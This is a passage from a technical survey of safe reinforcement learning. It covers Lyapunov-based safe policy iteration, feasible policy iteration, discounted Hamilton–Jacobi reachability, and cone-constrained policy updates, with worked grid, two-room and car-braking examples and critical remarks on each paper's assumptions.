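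Chow and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction when the error in each state is divided by the longest expected time left in the episode from that state. If that time is at most 200 steps, every update shrinks the largest scaled error by at least 0.5 per cent. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single value function, that of the best policy the limits permit. This policy may still be worse than the best policy the budget permits.

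### Making room for a better policy

To construct the limits, Chow and colleagues take the baseline's expected cost and add an auxiliary cost $\epsilon(s)\ge0$ for each visit to a state:

$$L_\epsilon(s)=\mathbb E_{\pi_B}\Big[\sum_t\big(d(s_t,a_t)+\epsilon(s_t)\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) describes this as the baseline's cost function with an extra cost per step. The agent never actually incurs the extra cost. It only leaves room in the limits for a policy that takes more risk than the baseline. If $Q_L(s,a)=d(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)L_\epsilon(s')$ is the risk of action $a$ as measured by the limits, the test becomes

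$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_B(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_L(s,a)\le\epsilon(s)$$

So $\epsilon(s)$ is the amount by which the new policy may be riskier than the baseline in state $s$.

The ideal auxiliary cost would make the limits equal to the expected cost of an optimal policy $\pi^*$. Chow and colleagues prove that such an auxiliary cost always exists if negative values are allowed:

$$\epsilon(s)=\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi_B(a\mid s)\big)\Big[d(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,D^{\pi^*}(s')\Big]$$

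In the example it is 0.2 in room B and 0 everywhere else. But calculating it requires the optimal policy, which is what the method is supposed to find. Chow and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound,

$$\epsilon^*(s)=2\,\bar T\,D_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(s),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi_B(a\mid s)\big|$$

where $\bar T$ is the greatest possible length of an episode and $D_{\max}$ the highest cost of a single step. The distance $\mathrm{TV}(s)$ is 0 if the two policies behave identically in $s$ and 1 if they never choose the same action.

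A large auxiliary cost can push the limit at the start state above the budget. To prevent this, Chow and colleagues assume that the baseline is already close to an optimal policy:

$$\max_s\epsilon^*(s)\le\min\left\{\frac{d_0-D^{\pi_B}(s_0)}{\bar T},\;\;D_{\max}\,\frac{\bar T D_{\max}-\bar D}{\bar T D_{\max}+\bar D}\right\}$$

Here $\bar D$ is the highest expected cost that any policy can incur from any state. The first term keeps the start state within the budget, and the second ensures that the optimal policy passes the test. Under this assumption, $L_{\epsilon^*}$ is a Lyapunov function, and the policies it permits include an optimal one (Theorem 1). The safe Bellman operator then gives the optimal value at the start state, and choosing the best permitted action probabilities in each state gives an optimal policy (Theorem 2).

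Chow and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, this is the first result to connect optimality in CMDPs with Bellman's principle. That claim is hard to accept because Piunovskiy and Mao published a dynamic programming method in 2000.

### How close the baseline must be

Checking the assumption directly requires a good estimate of the distance to an unknown optimal policy. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this, and a NeurIPS reviewer listed it as a main reservation about their paper.

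The assumption is also very strict. On their 25-by-25 grid, where the budget is 5 and $D_{\max}$ is 1, an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Even if the baseline never touches an obstacle, the first term requires

$$\mathrm{TV}(s)\le\frac{5}{2\times200^2}=0.0000625\quad\text{in every state}$$

Two deterministic policies that choose different moves in a cell have a distance of 1 there, so a deterministic baseline would have to match a deterministic optimum in all 625 cells.

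In fact, the assumption can hold for a baseline other than the optimum only if the budget makes no difference to the best achievable reward. The formula for the ideal auxiliary cost implies that it never exceeds $\bar T D_{\max}\mathrm{TV}(s)$. The agent collects it for at most $\bar T$ steps, so

$$D^{\pi^*}(s_0)-D^{\pi_B}(s_0)\le\bar T^2D_{\max}\max_s\mathrm{TV}(s)$$

The first term of the assumption requires twice the right-hand side to be at most $d_0-D^{\pi_B}(s_0)$. If the optimal policy uses the whole budget, so that $D^{\pi^*}(s_0)=d_0$, both inequalities can hold only if the distance is 0 in every state, which means the baseline is already optimal.

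An optimal policy that leaves part of the budget unused must achieve as much reward as the best unconstrained policy. Otherwise the agent could mix in a little of a more rewarding policy and get more reward without exceeding the budget. So the two theorems don't show how to improve a baseline when the budget limits the achievable reward. The safety guarantee does not depend on the assumption.

### The algorithm line by line

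Safe policy iteration approximates $\epsilon^*$ with the largest auxiliary cost that fits within the budget. The resulting limits are intended to permit an optimal policy. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) uses the same approximation with neural networks.

The algorithm starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that meets the budget. Each round begins by evaluating the constraint cost of the current policy $\pi_k$. The unused budget is $d_0-D^{\pi_k}(s_0)$. If $N_k(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ per episode, the auxiliary cost is the solution of the linear program

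$$\max_{\epsilon\ge0}\ \sum_s\epsilon(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_sN_k(s)\,\epsilon(s)\le d_0-D^{\pi_k}(s_0)$$

The limits $L_k$ are the current policy's expected constraint cost plus its expected auxiliary cost.

Next, the algorithm evaluates the reward $V^{\pi_k}$ as in ordinary policy iteration. It then improves the policy by solving a small linear program in each state:

$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot\mid s)\in\arg\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi_k}(s')\Big]$$

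$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[d(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,L_k(s')\Big]\le L_k(s)$$

Without the second line, this would be the improvement step of ordinary policy iteration. The only variables are the action probabilities in one state, and there is always a solution that mixes at most two actions. The new policy becomes the baseline for the next round.

The sum in the program for the auxiliary cost is largest when all of the cost is in the state with the fewest visits, because one unit in state $s$ uses $N_k(s)$ units of the budget. Chow and colleagues also consider an auxiliary cost that is the same in every state, which equals the unused budget divided by the expected length of an episode. If that length is hard to compute, the maximum length $\bar T$ can replace it, which makes the auxiliary cost smaller and keeps the policy safe.

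Every policy the algorithm produces meets the budget, because it passes the test with a limit of at most $d_0$ at the start state. Its reward is also at least as high as the previous policy's in every state, because the improvement step can keep the previous policy if there is nothing better. The previous policy always passes the new test, since the auxiliary cost is never negative.

The rewards must converge because they never fall and have an upper limit. The policies may not converge, since either linear program can have several equally good solutions. Chow and colleagues prove that the policies converge if both programs include a regulariser, a small extra term that leaves only one best solution. They do not guarantee that the final policy is optimal, but they report that it is often close in practice.

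Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues had already used the name in *Safe Policy Iteration* (2013) for a different method, whose updates are meant never to lower the reward. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues kept that meaning in the journal version (2021).

### The two rooms, round by round

Suppose the algorithm starts with the safe action in both rooms and uses the same auxiliary cost in every state. An episode has two steps, one at the start state and one in a room. Dividing the unused budget of 0.1 equally between them gives an auxiliary cost of 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05. The limit in each room is 0.05, which allows the risky action with probability 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25.

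The new policy fails with probability 0.05, so half the budget is left for the next round. The auxiliary cost is now 0.025. Adding it to the current expected cost of 0.05 in each room gives a limit of 0.075.

| Round | Auxiliary cost | Limit in each room | Probability of taking the risk | Failure probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 1.875 |
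| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0875 | 0.4375 | 0.0875 | 2.1875 |
| Limit of the sequence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Each round uses only half of the remaining budget, because the other half goes to the start state, where the agent has no decision to make. The reward approaches 2.5, below the optimum of 3.

More rounds would not help. At 2.5 the budget is used up, so the auxiliary cost is 0 and neither room may become riskier than it is. The agent would have to give up the risk in A to take more risk in B, but the improvement step treats each room separately and cannot make that exchange. CPO made that exchange when it started from the same policy.

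If the auxiliary cost may differ between states, the result depends on how the solver breaks a tie. The start state has one visit per episode and each room has half a visit. The program therefore assigns no auxiliary cost to the start state and a total of 0.2 to the two rooms, and any division of the 0.2 is equally good. If all of it goes to B, the agent takes the risk there and reaches the optimum of 3 in one round. If all of it goes to A, the agent earns 2 and has no budget left to improve. An even split gives 2.5. The regulariser added to secure convergence would produce this even split if it treats the rooms alike, as a small penalty on the square of each auxiliary cost does.

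The same problem occurs without a tie. Suppose the agent enters room A 49 per cent of the time and room B 51 per cent. The linear program then has a single solution, which assigns all the auxiliary cost to A. The agent always takes the risk there, fails with probability 0.098 and earns 1.96. The next round assigns the remaining 0.002 of the budget to A again, where the agent already takes the risk every time, so the algorithm never improves further. The best policy would take the risk in B about 98 per cent of the time and earn 3. The linear program misses this policy because it doesn't take rewards into account.

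Rarely visited states are also a problem. If the baseline never visits some state, auxiliary cost there uses none of the budget, and the program has no finite solution. A very large limit in that state wouldn't help, because entering it would then count as very risky in the test at neighbouring states. Chow and colleagues write that a larger auxiliary cost permits more policies, but raising it in one state can rule out actions that lead there.

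### Value iteration and the cost of computing

Chow and colleagues also propose safe value iteration, which updates the value function once per round instead of fully evaluating each policy. It chooses the best permitted action probabilities for the current values and then recalculates the limits with the resulting policy as the baseline. They prove that its policies stay within the budget and that its values converge, but they don't prove that the reward improves in every round.

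With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $K$ rounds, they give the complexity of both algorithms as

$$O\big(K|S||A|^3+K|S|^2|A|^2\big)$$

and that of the linear program over visits as $O(|S|^3|A|^3)$. For 625 states and four actions, and ignoring constant factors, this comes to about 6.3 million operations per round, compared with 15.6 billion for the linear program. The iterative algorithms are therefore faster if they need fewer than about 2,500 rounds.

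In the worst case, safe policy iteration needs $K=O(|S||A|\bar T\log\bar T)$ rounds, but Chow and colleagues found that it needed few in practice. On a larger grid of 60 by 60 cells, it converged after 60 rounds, while safe value iteration took about 200. Each round's improvement step took around 25 seconds, for a total of about 25 minutes for safe policy iteration and 83 minutes for safe value iteration. The linear program over visits found the exact optimum but took more than 9,500 seconds (about 158 minutes). Safe policy iteration was roughly six times faster than the linear program but did not guarantee an optimal result.

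In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) don't use the auxiliary cost. They estimate the constraint cost the agent has typically incurred by the time it reaches a state, and require that this plus the expected future cost stay within the budget. The agent has incurred no cost when it arrives in either of the two rooms, so the limit is 0.1 in each and the reward can't exceed 2.5.

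Their proof that every policy remains safe requires small updates. In each state, the distance between successive policies may be at most

$$\frac{d_0-D^{\pi_k}(s_0)}{2D_{\max}T^2}$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode. This is the same expression that the first term of Chow and colleagues' assumption imposes on the distance between the baseline and the optimum. Satija and colleagues can enforce it, because it compares two policies that the algorithm itself produces. But with the figures for the 25-by-25 grid it is at most 0.0000625, so replacing one move by another in a single cell would take at least 16,000 updates. They also note that the final policy may be suboptimal and leave the size of the gap as an open question.

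### Experiments on a grid with obstacles

Chow and colleagues tested the planning algorithms on the 25-by-25 grid with known dynamics. The agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal at a random position on the opposite side. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 1,000. With probability 0.05, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. The share of cells with obstacles ranged from 0 to 0.5, and the results are averages over 20 trials. All methods began with the policy that minimises the constraint cost.

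Safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and earned good returns at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also stayed safe and was nearly optimal when obstacles were sparse, but its returns fell as density rose, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. The Lagrangian method was close to optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget at higher densities, also because of numerical problems.

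The comparison included two simpler ways to turn the budget into a test at each state, each used with both policy iteration and value iteration. All four methods stayed safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. One of the tests divides the budget evenly over the longest possible episode, which allows an expected cost of only 5 ÷ 200 = 0.025 at the next step. If the noise picks each of the four neighbours equally often, an agent with obstacles on three sides has an expected cost of at least 0.0375, above this limit, even if it moves towards the free cell. In the two rooms, the same rule would allow a cost of 0.05 per step and a reward of 1.25, which is what safe policy iteration with a constant auxiliary cost earns after its first round. Safe policy iteration does better because it recalculates the limits and uses the budget that the previous policy left over.

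The other test goes back to a 1998 paper by Gábor and Kalmár. It replaces any expected cost below the budget with the budget itself, separately for each action, so a safe action cannot compensate for a risky one. In the two rooms, the risky action counts as 0.2 and the safe action as 0.1, so any chance of taking the risky action raises the average above the budget of 0.1. The test allows only the safe action, and the agent earns nothing.

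These results show that the Lyapunov limits can be much less conservative than simpler tests, but all the results come from one type of small problem. Chow and colleagues plot their averages with 80 per cent confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent and miss the true average about one time in five.

The reviewers recommended the paper, but one found that the algorithms needed a great deal of computation even on a grid. Another called the experiments very small and asked whether the approach would work on standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

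A third reviewer objected to the assumption that every episode ends within a fixed time under every policy. If the policy depends only on the current state, this implies that the agent never visits the same state twice, since a loop that can occur once can occur any number of times. But an agent on a grid can easily return to a cell. A time-out after 200 steps satisfies the assumption only if the state also records the current step, which would increase the number of states from 625 to as many as 125,000. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, because the inequality behind it holds after any number of steps.

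## Policy iteration over the states that can be kept safe

Safe policy iteration limits an average. To satisfy a hard constraint, an agent must know from which states it can still avoid failure forever. A state can be safe now even if the agent can no longer avoid failing later.

### Safe now, but too late to brake

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. At each step it either keeps its speed $v$ or lowers it by 1, then moves forward by the new speed. Its distance $x$ from the wall must never fall below 0, so $h=-x$. If the car brakes at every step, it moves $v-1$ metres, then $v-2$, and so on until it stands still. It can therefore stop in time only if

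$$x\ge(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1=\frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

At speed 3 the car needs 3 metres to stop. If the wall is only 2 metres away, full braking takes the car to distance 0 at speed 2, and then one metre past the wall. The state with distance 2 and speed 3 satisfies the constraint, but no policy can keep the car safe from there.

The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which that policy never violates the constraint. If a policy never brakes, its feasible region contains only the states in which the car is already standing still. The maximum feasible region contains every state that some policy can keep safe, which here means every state with $x\ge v(v-1)/2$. Yang and colleagues look for the policy that earns the most reward among those that stay safe from all of these states.

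### Putting a number on future failure

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, feasible policy iteration, identifies a policy's feasible region by computing a feasibility function $F^\pi$, which is zero inside the region and positive everywhere else. This avoids having to follow every trajectory forever, which is impossible. The function needs an update rule that works like a Bellman operator. The rule must be a contraction, so that repeated updates converge to $F^\pi$ from any starting guess, and monotone, so that a higher guess never produces a lower result.

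Yang and colleagues give two examples. Let $c(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and let $s'$ be the next state under the policy. The cost value function adds up all future violations, with later ones discounted:

$$F^\pi(s)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t c(s_t),\qquad F^\pi(s)=c(s)+\gamma F^\pi(s')$$

The constraint decay function depends only on the number of steps $N(s)$ until the first violation:

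$$F^\pi(s)=\gamma^{N(s)},\qquad F^\pi(s)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\gamma F^\pi(s')$$

If no violation ever occurs, $N$ is infinite and the constraint decay function $\gamma^N$ is 0. A car that starts braking at distance 2 from the wall and speed 3 hits the wall after two steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, the constraint decay function is $0.9^2=0.81$. If the car then stays past the wall, every later step is another violation, and the cost value function is $0.81/(1-0.9)=8.1$. The two functions have different values here, but they are zero in the same states.

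### Three steps per round

Feasible policy iteration adds a step between evaluation and improvement, so each round goes as follows:

1. Evaluate the reward $V^\pi$ of the current policy.
2. Compute $F^\pi$ to identify the policy's feasible region.
3. Improve the policy, by a different rule inside the region than outside it.

Outside the region, the new policy takes the action that leads to the lowest value of $F^\pi$. With the constraint decay function, this action delays the first violation the longest. Inside the region, the new policy considers only actions whose next state is also in the region, and takes the one with the highest $r(s,a)+\gamma V^\pi(s')$.

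Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 for each metre it moves, so that it gains by approaching the wall quickly. Its top speed is 3, and its initial policy is never to brake. In the first round, every moving state lies outside the region, and braking delays the crash in nearly all of them. Among the states that can be saved, the only exception is distance 3 at speed 3. Whether or not the car brakes there, coasting from the next state leads to a crash one step later. The two actions tie, and we can assume that the policy keeps its old action of not braking.

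| Policy | Shortest safe distance at speed 1 | At speed 2 | At speed 3 | Return from distance 6 at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | none | none | none | crashes |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.90 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5.34 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5.61 |

After the first round, the car brakes to a stop 3 metres short of the wall. In the second round it learns to use that space, but it still has to brake at once from distance 6, because keeping its speed would take it to distance 3 at speed 3, a state not yet in the feasible region. That state joins the region in the same round, so in the third round the car can pass through it, moving 3, 2 and 1 metres, which is the fastest safe approach. A feasible region that is too small reduces reward as well as safety, because it rules out safe manoeuvres.

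### Why the region never shrinks

Write $R^{\pi'}$ for the update rule of the new policy $\pi'$. Outside the region, the new policy picks the action with the lowest result, and inside the region it stays where $F^\pi$ is zero. One update of the old function with the new rule therefore can't raise it in any state. Because the rule is monotone, further updates can't raise it either:

$$F^\pi\;\ge\;R^{\pi'}F^\pi\;\ge\;(R^{\pi'})^2F^\pi\;\ge\;\dots\;\ge\;F^{\pi'}$$

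Every state where $F^\pi$ was zero still has value zero under the new policy, so the region cannot shrink. A similar argument shows that the reward never falls in any state of the old region.

The contraction gives the speed of convergence. If $F^*$ is the lowest feasibility function that any policy achieves, then after $k$ rounds

$$\max_s\big|F^{\pi_k}(s)-F^*(s)\big|\le\gamma^k\max_s\big|F^{\pi_0}(s)-F^*(s)\big|$$

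The bound shrinks by the same factor in every round, so convergence is geometric. For the constraint decay function, $F^*$ is 0 in any state that some policy can keep safe, so the bound gives $\gamma^{N}\le\gamma^k$. This means that after $k$ rounds, any avoidable failure still ahead is at least $k$ steps away. In a finite deterministic environment, a trajectory that returns to an earlier state without failing will never fail, so the region is complete after at most as many rounds as there are states.

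The guarantee for reward is weaker at first. Under it, the policies approach or exceed the best reward available to a car that never leaves the *initial* feasible region. If the first policy is unsafe almost everywhere, this guarantees very little. Yang and colleagues point out that any later policy can count as the initial one, and the guarantee then applies to its larger region. If we start from the policy after round 1, the best return from distance 6 at speed 3 within its region is 5.34. Round 2 reaches this return and round 3 exceeds it.

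All of this requires a finite number of states and actions, deterministic dynamics, and exact evaluation of both functions in every round. The two-room example doesn't meet these requirements because chance decides which room the agent enters. The algorithm also does not make training safe. Unlike safe policy iteration, it can start from a policy that crashes, which is useful in a computer model but not for a car that has to learn by driving.

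### Tests on twelve tasks

For continuous tasks, Yang and colleagues replace the tables of values with neural networks and combine their method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A network's output is rarely exactly zero, so they count a state as feasible if its estimated constraint decay function is below 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99, this means the first violation is at least 230 steps away. They argue that this threshold is valid if a system that can avoid violations for some finite time can avoid them forever. This condition holds for a car that has stopped, but may not hold for a robot whose battery is running down.

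They tested feasible policy iteration on four grid worlds, four classic control tasks and four robot navigation tasks. In all four grid worlds, which used tables, it quickly reached zero violations and the best return. The Lagrangian method was slower and oscillated while it adjusted its multiplier, whereas feasible policy iteration removes actions as soon as it identifies them as infeasible.

For the classic control tasks, each final policy was run from a grid of starting states that could all be kept safe. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation and, in brackets, a return score. A score of 0 matches a near-optimal controller with full knowledge of the system, and −1 matches a random policy.

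| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration with SAC | 0 (−0.01) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.10) | 0 (−0.03) |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0 (−0.20) | 0 (−0.22) | 0 (−0.59) | 8.9 (−5.81) |
| CPO | 4.2 (0.17) | 100 (−17.56) | 0 (−0.04) | 0 (−0.06) |
| SAC with a handmade barrier function | 4.2 (−0.07) | 0 (−3.84) | 8.7 (−1.34) | 31.1 (−28.43) |
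| Controller that ignores the constraint | 20.8 (0.49) | 43.5 (0.17) | 17.4 (1.14) | 100 (0.03) |

Only feasible policy iteration had no violations on any of the four tasks. Among the safe policies, however, CPO had a higher return on the pendulum, and the Lagrangian method had a slightly higher return on lane keeping. The percentages are consistent with a very small test, with 15 starting states for the quadrotor and 23 or 24 for the other tasks, each repeated with three training runs. Zero violations in so few starts is encouraging but does not establish a hard guarantee. On the navigation tasks, where a robot must avoid hazards while reaching a goal or pushing a box, violations were near zero but did not disappear.

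### Whether it was the first

Yang and colleagues claim too much when they call their algorithm the first foundational dynamic programming algorithm for safe reinforcement learning. Chow and colleagues' safe policy iteration, from 2018, is also a dynamic programming algorithm that improves the reward while respecting a constraint. Yang and colleagues cite it among methods that turn the problem into a series of unconstrained ones, and they criticise those methods for converging slowly and giving no guarantee for intermediate policies. That criticism fits the Lagrangian method but not safe policy iteration, which has no multiplier to adjust and whose main attraction is its guarantee for intermediate policies.

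Safe policy iteration and feasible policy iteration share an improvement rule in one special case, when safe policy iteration has a budget of 0, its baseline never fails, and actions have deterministic outcomes. With no unused budget to distribute, the limit in each state is the baseline's own expected cost. The test in a feasible state then allows only actions that lead to another feasible state, which is the rule feasible policy iteration applies inside its region.

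The new parts are the rule for states outside the region, the proof that the region grows to its maximum, and the convergence to an optimal policy, which Chow and colleagues could not guarantee. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that this is the first policy iteration to enlarge the region and improve reward together under a hard constraint. An obvious alternative is to find the maximum feasible region first, then run ordinary policy iteration with only the actions that keep the system inside it. Yang and colleagues reject this order as inefficient because the reward could not improve until the feasibility function had converged.

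### Recording the worst moment

The constraint decay function records when the first violation happens, but not how serious it is or how narrowly the agent avoided one. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, records the worst safety margin along the whole trajectory:

$$H^\pi(s)=\max_{t\ge0}h(s_t)$$

A car that brakes fully from distance 6 at speed 3 stops 3 metres from the wall, so $H=-3$. From distance 2 at speed 3 it ends up one metre past the wall, so $H=1$. The policy is safe from every state with $H\le0$.

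The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one from the next state on, so

$$H^\pi(s)=\max\{h(s),\,H^\pi(s')\}$$

This equation can have many solutions. When the car stands still 3 metres from the wall, the next state is the same as the present one, so the equation becomes $H=\max\{-3,H\}$. The correct value of −3 solves it, but so do 0 and 5. A learning algorithm that starts with a guess of 5 will never correct it.

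Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, repair this with a discount factor. In the notation of *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026), adapted to the symbols used here, their equation is

$$H^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,H^\pi(s')\}$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The update is now a contraction with a single solution. For the stationary car with $\gamma=0.9$, a guess of 5 becomes 4.2 after one update and approaches −3 as the updates are repeated. Fisac and colleagues checked values learned this way against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than standard grid-based methods can handle.

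However, discounting makes the result too optimistic. Suppose the car is 9 metres from the wall at speed 5 and needs 10 metres to stop. Under full braking, its distance from the wall falls from 9 metres to 5, 2, 0 and finally −1, which is one metre past the wall. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted values, calculated backwards from the final position, are 1, 0.9, 0.61, 0.05 and −0.86. The value for the starting state is negative, so the method classifies that state as safe although a crash is certain. With $\gamma=0.99$ the value is 0.80, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. For a pure avoidance task, discounting can only err by classifying unsafe states as safe, because the discounted value can never exceed the true worst margin.

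A designer can reduce the error by moving $\gamma$ towards 1, but this slows convergence. Shrinking an initial error to 1 per cent of its original size takes 44 updates with $\gamma=0.9$ and 459 with $\gamma=0.99$. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) also compares results for $\gamma=1$, where the contraction guarantee no longer applies. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues' discount as ad hoc. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another discounted equation whose stronger contraction can speed up learning.

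Discounting does not have to enlarge the safe set. If the agent must also reach a target, stopping early counts against it, and *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the discounted set then never includes a state from which the task is impossible. The constraint decay function avoids the problem in another way, since $\gamma^N$ is positive for every finite $N$. Yang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 gives up part of this advantage, because it treats a sufficiently late failure as no failure. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for a value that rewards the agent only when it first arrives safely at a base set. Discounting changes the size of this value but not the states in which it is positive.

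### One value for reward and safety

A reachability value can tell the agent how to stay safe but not how to do its task. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two in a single value. Let $g=-h$ be the safety margin, so that positive numbers are safe, and let $Y(s,a)$ be the discounted worst margin if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. Leaving out the disturbances that they also plan for, their joint value is

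$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r(s,a),g(s)\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],\;Y(s,a)\Big\}$$

As long as the margins are larger than the rewards, neither minimum has any effect and the equation reduces to the ordinary $Q=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\max Q]$. When an action leads towards failure, $Y$ is negative and caps the value, however much reward the action would earn. Rewards are never negative here, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest $Q$ will prefer a safe one.

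This works only if the units match. A safe action with a small margin would also have its value capped if its total reward were larger than the margin. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply all margins by a constant $K$. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward per step and $\delta$ the smallest worst margin that a safe policy can have in any state, their proof requires at least

$$K^*=\frac{(2-\gamma)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

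In the braking example, a car that touches the wall at distance 0 is still safe, so $\delta$ is 0 and no finite $K$ is large enough. Adding half a metre to every margin gives $\delta=0.5$ but makes discounting even more optimistic. From distance 5 at speed 3, keeping the speed leads to certain failure, yet with $\gamma=0.9$ that action has a safety value of 0.45, whereas Rao and colleagues assume that such values are negative. With $\gamma=0.99$ the value is −0.40, as required, but $K^*$ rises to 606. They acknowledge that large values of $K$ can cause numerical problems, and in practice they set $K$ as high as they can by trial and error.

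Random outcomes cause another problem because $Y$ averages over next states. In the two-room example, suppose success has a margin of 1 and failure a margin of −1. The average after a risky action is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which looks safe even though the agent fails one time in five. A failure margin of −9 would lower the average to −1, and the action would look unsafe. The guarantee assumes that unsafe actions have negative safety values. The first choice of margins violates this assumption, so the designer must choose margins that satisfy it before the guarantee applies.

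The two values also depend on each other, because $Q$ determines the policy, the policy determines $Y$, and $Y$ caps $Q$. The update of $Q$ is a contraction when $Y$ is fixed, and the update of $Y$ is a contraction when the policy is fixed, but the combined update need not be. Suppose that near the wall, braking has a value of 2.00 and keeping the speed has a value of 1.99. Changing either value by 0.02 can switch the policy from stopping to crashing, which makes $Y$ jump from positive to negative. An arbitrarily small difference in $Q$ can therefore become a large difference after the update, which cannot happen with a contraction.

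Rao and colleagues deal with this by updating $Y$ with larger steps than $Q$, and the ratio of $Q$'s step size to $Y$'s tends to zero. If the steps are $n^{-0.6}$ for $Y$ and $1/n$ for $Q$, for example, $Q$'s steps are a hundred times smaller after 100,000 updates. By the time $Q$ has changed noticeably, $Y$ has almost settled on the safety of the current policy. This does not remove the jumps at ties between actions, so the proof must allow for several tied policies at once. It shows convergence to a set of optimal value functions, all of which agree on the safe actions.

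The proof covers finite problems with bounded estimates and unbiased targets. Unbiased targets are hard to get from single samples when the dynamics are random, because the minimum of an average is not the average of the minimums. The proof also assumes that learning ends up close to a set of value functions whose policies are safe. Near this set, the idealised learning process moves towards it and never leaves once inside. There is no guarantee that learning from an arbitrary start will get close to the set, or that the agent is safe during learning. Only the converged policy is guaranteed to be both safe at all times and optimal among safe policies. This guarantee no longer holds with neural networks, and in tests the violations were near zero but not always zero.

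### Improving reward and risk in the same step

A learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network needs a direction in which to change the policy, and the direction that raises reward may also raise risk. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, first replace the yes-or-no violation in the constraint decay function with a graded score $u(s)$ between 0 and 1, which grows with the size of the violation:

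$$F^\pi(s)=u(s)+\gamma\big(1-u(s)\big)\,\mathbb E\big[F^\pi(s')\big]$$

The function is still zero exactly at the states from which the policy stays safe forever, and its update is still a contraction. Its average over the starting states is the measure of risk.

Suppose the direction that raises reward fastest is (3, 0) and the direction that lowers risk fastest is (−0.6, 0.8), so the two partly oppose each other. Their average, (1.2, 0.4), would raise risk because the reward direction is longer. Hao and colleagues remove from each direction the part that opposes the other, which leaves (1.92, 1.44) and (0, 0.8). They then combine these in equal contributions to get (0.48, 0.96). A small enough step in this direction raises reward and lowers risk. The same is true of every positive combination of the two corrected directions, and these combinations form the cone that the method is named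 after.

The finite-step result is that after a limited number of updates, the measured risk comes within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value the policy class can reach, and stays there. The policy later reaches a point where no small change would noticeably improve reward without adding risk. The proof requires exact gradients, smooth objectives and a condition that rules out getting stuck at high risk. The result limits average risk, so it does not ensure that every starting state is safe.

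The limit on the number of updates is about 2.6 trillion when the risk tolerance is 0.01, the threshold for nearly opposite directions is 0.1, and the constants that describe the problem are all 1. Hao and colleagues needed only 1,600 updates in an emergency-braking task much like the example above, but with continuous speeds and braking forces. Their policy stopped in time from all 15 starting states, and its cost averaged 1.05 per cent above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time from all 15, but its cost was 39 per cent above the optimum. Three other methods each failed from at least one starting state.

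On four harder navigation tasks, feasible policy iteration violated the constraint in 0.3 to 4.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 4.8 to 83.6 per cent for a predecessor. The predecessor was slightly safer with a simple point robot. With a simulated racing car, it earned almost twice the return of feasible policy iteration but violated the constraint in most episodes.

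## Lyapunov functions for stability and for neural-network policies

Chow and colleagues use a Lyapunov function to keep an expected cost within a budget. Control engineers had long used such functions to prove that a system returns to a chosen state, its equilibrium, after a disturbance.

### A function that falls at every step

Let $f(x)$ be the state that follows $x$ under a given controller, and let the equilibrium be 0. In the control-theory sense, $V$ is a Lyapunov function on a region around the equilibrium if

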